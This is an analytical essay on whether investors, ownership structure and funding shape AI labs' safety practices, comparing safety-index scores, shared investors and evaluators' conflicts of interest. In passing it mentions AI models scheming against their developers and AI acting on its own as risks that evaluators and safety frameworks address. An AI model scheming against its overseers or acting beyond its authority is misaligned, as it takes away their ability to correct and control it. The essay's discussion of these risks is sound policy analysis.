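In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend studied new airline routes that shortened the trip between an investor and a company it already owned part of. Because the investor had already chosen the company, the new route could change only how easily the investor could visit. Companies whose investors got a shorter trip went on to produce more patents and were more likely to go public or find a buyer.

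Airlines do open routes to places that are growing anyway, so the researchers compared companies in the same area, only some of which had an investor at the other end of the new route. Almost 90 percent of the venture capitalists they surveyed said that direct flights increase their contact with the companies they fund.

Investors can evidently change a company by paying attention to it. But the changes they made served their own goals, which were growth and a profitable sale. An investor who visits an AI lab every week might ask about safety tests or about delays to the next model.

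### Selling shares or voting them

An investor who dislikes what a company does can sell its shares or try to change the company from inside. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), a mathematical model of companies that harm outsiders.

Suppose a factory could spend $10 million to prevent $50 million of pollution damage to its neighbors. If some shareholders sell in protest, the share price falls, and people who don't mind the damage buy the shares at a discount. The factory's owners are still better off polluting unless the protest reduces its value by more than $10 million.

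Now suppose the shareholders vote on whether to stop the damage. Stopping it would cost someone who owns a ten-thousandth of the factory $1,000, while everyone together would gain $40 million. Even if she values a dollar for others only as much as a hundredth of a cent for herself, that gain is worth $4,000 to her, so she votes yes. In the model, if most investors care about others at least a little, voting gives the best result for society and selling shares does not. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, but neither usually solves the problem.

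Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift, in which shareholders sell to a harmful bidder even though they care about the harm, is consistent with this because it concerns selling shares rather than voting. A shareholder who sells to a bidder gets the extra money for herself and barely affects the outcome, while a shareholder who votes gains from voting for harm only if her side wins.

Investors can also write their wishes into a contract. *Contracts with (Social) Benefits* (2021), by Christopher Geczy, Jessica Jeffers and colleagues, examined the contracts of impact funds, whose investors say they want a social benefit as well as a return. It found that fund managers' pay still usually depended on financial results. The funds pursued their social aims in other ways, such as rules about what they could invest in and committees that gave investors a say.

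These investors had strong reasons to pay managers directly for social impact, but they mostly didn't, which suggests that it is hard to do. Profit can be measured to the dollar, but a manager paid for a social result may pursue the metric used to measure it instead of the result itself. An AI lab whose funding depended on passing a safety test would have a similar reason to choose an easy test.

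### What applies to AI labs

Of these findings, the one about cash probably applies best to AI labs. Testing a model and delaying its release cost money now, and the benefit is avoiding a disaster later. AI labs have had little trouble raising money lately, so their conduct may look better than it would in a downturn. The research on factories and airlines suggests that if funding became scarce, safety spending would fall even if no investor asked for cuts. But safety at the large airlines Rose studied did not clearly depend on profits, which leaves some doubt.

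Rare, catastrophic harm is much harder to study than injuries. The airlines in Rose's study averaged one fatal accident every six years, and even with 30 years of records she could not estimate the causes of these accidents very precisely. A lab may never have a catastrophe, or may have one so severe that nobody survives to study it. Smaller incidents are more common, but Rose warns that careful airlines may report more of them. Similarly, a lab that publishes many problems could be safer than one that publishes none.

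Gilje and Wittry's study of coal mines is the closest comparison to AI labs, because it found that publicly listed owners accepted more of the risks that rarely cause harm. A lab under pressure to release a model might similarly keep the tests that catch common, embarrassing failures and drop the ones for unlikely disasters. Customers would notice if a chatbot made up facts, but not if the lab had skipped testing whether it would help with biological weapons.

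In most of these studies, the victims also have some connection to the company. Workers can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, and passengers can choose another airline. Most people a dangerous AI model might harm are neither employees nor customers of the lab. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but shareholders of a lab worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion. Even rational shareholders would then want only a small fraction of the precautions that everyone else would want.

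Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurance, outside audits, customers' purchasing standards and investors' own checks could make unsafe AI more expensive for the companies that build it. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Caskey and Ozel's results support the general idea, because financial pressure harmed safety less where injuries cost the employer more. But an insurer that has never seen an AI catastrophe will struggle to price coverage for one, and no insurer could pay for a large one.

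Requiring companies to publish safety records may improve safety on its own. Gilje and Wittry cite earlier research on a US law that made listed companies include mine safety records in their financial reports. The research found that mines owned by those companies became safer and less productive. But those companies all had to report the same facts, while AI labs still largely decide what to test and how to describe the results.

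Finally, these studies mostly concern companies whose owners can replace the managers. A private equity firm can fire a chief executive the day after a buyout, but outside shareholders can't fire the chief executive of SpaceX or Anthropic. Founders who control a lab are more like the private coal owners. Gilje and Wittry found that a listing made safety worse only at mines near the company's headquarters, which suggests that private owners had taken more care where they lived among the miners. Safety also worsened under listed owners when inspectors moved farther away, but not under private owners. An owner with that much power can choose to be careful for personal reasons, but the coal data don't show what happens when the owner doesn't care.

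## Shared investors and shared evaluators across labs

Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX have both invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which makes it possible to compare different labs with the same investor. If MGX's money made a lab more or less careful about safety, the three labs should behave somewhat alike.

Checking this requires a measure of safety conduct that covers every lab. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In these frameworks, companies explain how they will handle severe risks from their models.

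| Developer | Founding money | Main holders in late 2026 | Who controls it | Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | People worried about AI risk | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%), the founders (about 10%) | Seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | Donors | Microsoft (27%) and the OpenAI Foundation (26%) in October 2025, SoftBank (about 13%) | OpenAI Foundation | C (2.28) | 33% |
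| Google DeepMind | Private investors, among them Tallinn and Musk | Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | Venture capital, then advertising revenue | Mark Zuckerberg and public shareholders | Zuckerberg | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| xAI | Musk and private investors | SpaceX | Musk | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund | Its founder and the hedge fund, as of 2025 | Its founder | F (0.47) | No framework |
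| Mistral | Venture capital | Founders, venture funds and the chip equipment maker ASML, as of 2025 | Founders and investors | F (0.33) | No framework |

### How the scores are made

The Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities or protects whistleblowers. They sorted the indicators into six domains and sent the evidence to seven outside experts. Each expert gave companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, using an absolute standard. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

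The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret, so outsiders can't tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, through their publications and a 35-question survey that only five of the nine companies answered. xAI didn't respond, for the first time since the index began.

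Answering the survey is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Companies therefore score higher for cooperating with the institute and agreeing with its politics, but the effect is small. If the experts weighed all ten indicators equally, going from no marks to full marks on one would add only about 0.07 to a company's overall score.

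SaferAI's method is narrower and easier to check. Stelling and colleagues read only the published frameworks and scored each one from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted four parts equally: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent, for an average of 34. A company loses points for writing that it "may" do something instead of that it "will." The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

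A score for a written policy doesn't prove how careful a company is, since the company may break its promises or do more than it writes down. SaferAI's score for Anthropic is also based on the May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause that the company has since dropped.

Both measures give points for how a company is owned and run, so anyone who uses them to ask whether ownership affects safety is partly comparing ownership with itself. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the Safety Index has an indicator for company structure. Without the governance part of SaferAI's ratings, OpenAI averages about 33 percent and Anthropic 29, which reverses their order. In the Safety Index, however, Anthropic leads four of the five domains other than governance.

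### Investors with more than one lab

The investors publicly known to have backed at least two of the three labs include:

- Nvidia and MGX, which have backed all three.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Singapore's Temasek, which have backed Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Google, AMD, the venture firm Sequoia and Qatar's sovereign fund, which have backed Anthropic and either xAI or its parent, SpaceX.

The real overlap is larger, because companies rarely name every investor in a funding round. Index funds also own Alphabet and Meta, and can now buy SpaceX and Anthropic.

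If the same investors back labs that behave differently, those investors can't be the reason for the difference. MGX has backed labs with grades of C+, C and F, so something else must explain the gap, such as the founders, the early funders or the kind of business each lab runs.

Some of the shared investors also build AI models and have their own safety frameworks. SaferAI scored Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks at 18 percent and Nvidia's at 16, about half of what Anthropic's and OpenAI's scored. If these investors had set the standard at the labs they fund, the labs' frameworks would probably look more like their own. It therefore seems unlikely that Anthropic learned its safety policy from Amazon, though the investors may have written less because their models are less capable.

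The argument addresses only differences between labs. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared investors' impatience lowers each lab's safety score by 10 points. The gap between the labs would stay the same, so comparing the labs would not reveal the harm. Even if the labs had exactly the same investors, that would not prove that investors are harmless.

### Equal names, unequal rights

The same investor can have much more influence at one lab than at another. Suppose the shared investors want every lab to release its models sooner, and that complying fully would lower a lab's safety score by 10 points. A lab that has to comply halfway would lose 5 points, while one that can almost ignore them would lose 1. Investors would then account for a 4-point difference between the two labs, even though both have the same investors.

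Votes create little difference of this kind, because at all three labs an ordinary investor loses any vote against the people in charge.

Influence outside the boardroom varies more. Microsoft had a lot of leverage over OpenAI in the 2023 crisis, but it invested in Anthropic late, as one of several suppliers, so its stake in both labs is poor evidence that they face the same pressure. Nvidia is better evidence, because all three labs want its chips. MGX comes closest to being only an investor, though it also funds data centers.

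A larger problem is that the shared investors rarely control the labs. Different people control each one: Anthropic's founders and trustees, OpenAI's foundation, and Musk at xAI. The overlap argument can rule out Nvidia or MGX as the source of the labs' differences, but it can't rule out Musk. He is both xAI's founder and the main owner of its parent, so it makes little sense to ask whether the founder or the investor matters more there.

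### What the first money may have left behind

A funder can affect a lab long after selling its shares if the lab still follows rules or employs people that the funder's early money paid for. A comparison of only the current shareholders would miss this influence.

OpenAI offers the best evidence for such a legacy. Donors funded a charity in 2015, and its legal form later gave two attorneys general the power to demand concessions. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 90 percent for safety oversight by a board committee, one of the highest marks in their study. The committee was formed long after most of the donations, but it belongs to the nonprofit that the donors funded, which OpenAI's present investors would probably not have created.

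Anthropic's rules are harder to trace to its early funders. It set up its trust in 2023, the year Google and Amazon became its main sources of money, and no early backer is known to have demanded it. By April 2026, nearly all of Anthropic's capital was commercial, yet the company says it expanded the trust's powers that month by letting it request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. If the founders wanted these rules anyway, that would explain the timing better than the lingering influence of Tallinn's money.

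Early money may also have shaped who works at a lab. A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2021 because its backers took AI risk seriously might now run a safety team and hire people with similar views. This is plausible, but the first funders' influence is nearly impossible to separate from the founders', because the two groups chose each other. A first funder who fears AI is also not enough to give a lab a good safety grade, since Musk's xAI has the lowest grade of any American company in the index.

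### Are the labs becoming more alike?

The scores don't suggest that labs with similar investors are gradually coming to behave alike. If they were, the remaining differences could be left over from earlier years. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic 2.67 points and xAI 1.17. Seven months later Anthropic had 2.66 and xAI 0.65, so the gap had grown from 1.5 points to about 2. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI barely changed.

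The institute changed the index slightly between the two editions. It added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. The new indicators probably didn't cause xAI's fall, because they belong to a domain in which xAI already had an F. xAI fell most in governance and information sharing, and its failure to answer the survey may have contributed. Two editions are too few to establish a trend.

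The labs resemble each other more in their written safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most frameworks cover the same dangers, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI acting on its own, and use similar methods to look for them. They differ in how often a company must test a model, how dangerous a result has to be before the company acts, and what it must then do. For example, one company may promise to pause development, while another also promises to delete the model.

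The labs have also become more alike in weakening their safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. xAI loosened its rules as well. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 used "would" to describe the company's actions, while the final version of August often used "may". The final version also left out the draft's limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released between the two versions, had exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks.

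Rivalry explains this shared retreat better than shared investors do, since Google DeepMind and Meta also retreated without holding funding rounds. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta acts only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Rules like these can spread a retreat, because when one lab relaxes its precautions, other labs can more easily justify doing the same.

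Laws may also be making the labs more alike. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to submit a framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or expanded frameworks as deadlines approached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), however, suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with a lasting one.

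### Labs that a parent company pays for

Google DeepMind and Meta are close to a natural experiment in how AI labs behave without AI investors. Google pays for DeepMind out of its revenue, mostly from advertising, and Meta pays for its models the same way, so neither has to persuade a venture firm to fund its next model. Alphabet and Meta do have shareholders, but Google's two founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, and Zuckerberg holds most of them at Meta.

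Google DeepMind scores below Anthropic and OpenAI in the Safety Index, and Meta is well behind all three. If outside investors were the main threat to safety, Google DeepMind and Meta should do better than the rest. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and had no outside investors in its first years, has an F. Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek average about 1.3 points, compared with about 1.5 for Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. That difference means little with so few companies, and scores in both groups range from about 2 points or more down to less than half a point.

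Google DeepMind and Meta also have similar shareholders and founder control, yet they differ by almost 0.7 points. Ownership doesn't explain much of that difference either.

Labs without AI investors didn't have stronger oversight either. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 12 percent on governance and Meta 15 percent, both below the median of 20 percent. An earlier version of DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that review safety decisions, but the next version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute says it's unclear who at the company could stop a release against its executives' wishes.

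Meta received SaferAI's highest score for working out how a model could lead to a catastrophe, and it was the only one of the eight companies in both editions of the Safety Index whose score rose. But the institute criticizes Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars a former employee from disparaging the company, which may discourage others from reporting problems.

Both labs face commercial pressure. They compete with ChatGPT and Claude for users, and Google sells its models to many of Anthropic's customers. A parent company can also be a more demanding investor than any venture fund, because it can replace the lab's managers and cut its budget the same day. These labs don't need to raise money from outside investors, but that hasn't made them noticeably safer.

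### Would a shared owner want less racing?

Economists have a theory that common ownership weakens competition. An investor that owns shares in two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other, so it may prefer that they compete less. This usually worries regulators, because less competition can mean higher prices. In AI, weaker competition might have a benefit if a shared investor wanted both labs to slow down and test their models properly.

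The investor's gain from one lab's decision is:

gain = share of lab A × change in A's value + share of lab B × change in B's value

Suppose, with invented numbers, that if lab A releases a model early, its value rises by $10 billion and lab B's falls by $8 billion. The early release also makes an accident more likely, at an expected cost of $1.5 billion to each lab. An investor who owns 10 percent of A alone gains $850 million from the early release, but one who owns 10 percent of both labs loses $100 million and would prefer that A wait.

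Investors' actual stakes in rival labs are less equal. Google owns all of DeepMind but only 13.4 percent of Anthropic. If Gemini gains a dollar of value at Claude's expense, Google loses about 13 cents on its Anthropic shares, for a net gain of about 87 cents. Amazon's $50 billion pledge would buy about 6 percent of OpenAI at that round's valuation, less than half of Amazon's share in Anthropic, so Amazon would profit if Anthropic took business from OpenAI.

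Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to the labs, and labs buy more of both when they race each other. If a race lost one of these investors $100 million on its shares, it might still earn far more from the extra sales. The companies with the most overlapping stakes may therefore have the least interest in slowing the labs down. The theory fits a fund such as Temasek better, since it sells the labs nothing.

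An investor that wanted labs to race less would still need a way to influence them. Lichtenberg compares Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic to Microsoft's 1997 deal to rescue Apple. Such shares let a company profit from a competitor without directing it. A shared investor could still talk to both labs' managers, but passing messages between them about release dates could break competition law.

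No shared investor is publicly known to have asked labs to slow down. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly asked its investors not to back its rivals, which suggests that its managers saw shared investors as a threat. Nvidia and MGX both invested in OpenAI that year, and both have since backed Anthropic and xAI.

The labs' leaders have shown more support for a pause than their investors have. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause. But they would stop only if their main rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none has offered to go first. An investor in all the American labs would be well placed to help them agree. If such an investor proposed terms for a pause, or offered to keep funding any lab that joined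 one, that would be the first good evidence for the theory in AI.

### Who pays the evaluators

All of these comparisons depend on scores, and some of the people behind them have a financial interest in the labs. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The institute's index ranked Anthropic first in its two latest editions.

Experts set the index's grades, and the institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. But its staff choose the experts, the indicators and the evidence. In its list of the index's limitations, the institute warns that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgments, but doesn't mention Tallinn's investment. Its survey asks AI companies to declare any financial or governance ties to the outside groups that test their models, and the same information about the institute would help readers of the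 index.

The institute's grades don't consistently favor companies with ties to it. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but xAI received an F. Anthropic received only a C+. The institute's experts criticized Anthropic's military work, and the institute urged the company to restore its promise to pause.

Only a very large bias could explain the whole ranking. If the experts had overrated Anthropic by a full letter grade in every domain, its true score would be 1.66. That would put it behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but ahead of Meta and a full point ahead of xAI. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is only 0.38 points, so a much smaller bias could reverse it.

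SaferAI discloses a different conflict of interest. It helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, then ranked that framework third of twelve, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. This could be favoritism, or G42 may have scored well because it took SaferAI's advice about what a good framework contains. SaferAI's work with G42 has no obvious effect on how the other companies rank against each other.

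A third ranking comes from AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, which gave its largest weights to testing for dangerous abilities and to preventing models from scheming against their developers. The three agree on the first and last of the five leading American and British labs, but not on the order in between:

| | Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
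| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |
| Meta | 4th | 3rd | 4th |
| xAI | 5th | 5th | 5th |

This agreement would be stronger evidence if the three rankings were independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains, and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for part of another. A mistake by SaferAI or AI Lab Watch could therefore appear in both its own ranking and the institute's.

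The evaluators also have similar ideas about what a careful lab does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published one that September. Because Anthropic helped pioneer these documents, it naturally does well when evaluators grade them. Someone who cared more about privacy, copyright or lost jobs might rank the labs quite differently.

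A ranking from outside this circle would be a useful check, but there are few candidates. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity*, hosted by the University of Toronto, scores models on subjects such as human rights, democracy and historical accuracy. In its preliminary results from early 2026, two Claude models took the top two places with 81 and 79 points, ahead of OpenAI's best at 76. This agrees with the other rankings, but the certificate measures how a model answers questions, so a lab could score well and still break every promise about testing and delays. The university's role as host also doesn't show who funds the work.

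Facts that need no expert judgment are a better check on the bottom of the ranking. Anyone can confirm from the dates that xAI's risk plan and its Grok 4 safety report were late. Such facts are less help in deciding whether Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, because both publish a great deal and both have withdrawn promises.

Evaluators may find it harder to stay independent as the labs' shareholders give away more money. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what major funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

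| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Tie to a lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $400 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz, its main funder, invested in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | Owns part of OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in Anthropic's first two rounds |

The bulletin doesn't show how much of this money comes from selling lab shares, and Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook. But the sums could soon be much larger. The stock that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away was worth around $112 billion at the offer price. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety groups, it would exceed what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on them in 2026.

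A small nonprofit that hopes for a grant from an Anthropic founder may soften what it writes about Anthropic without being asked, and one that hopes for a grant from OpenAI's foundation may do the same for OpenAI. This could help the two labs at the top of the rankings, but not xAI. Evaluators could make this influence easier to judge by publishing how much of their budget comes from people who own shares in the companies they grade.
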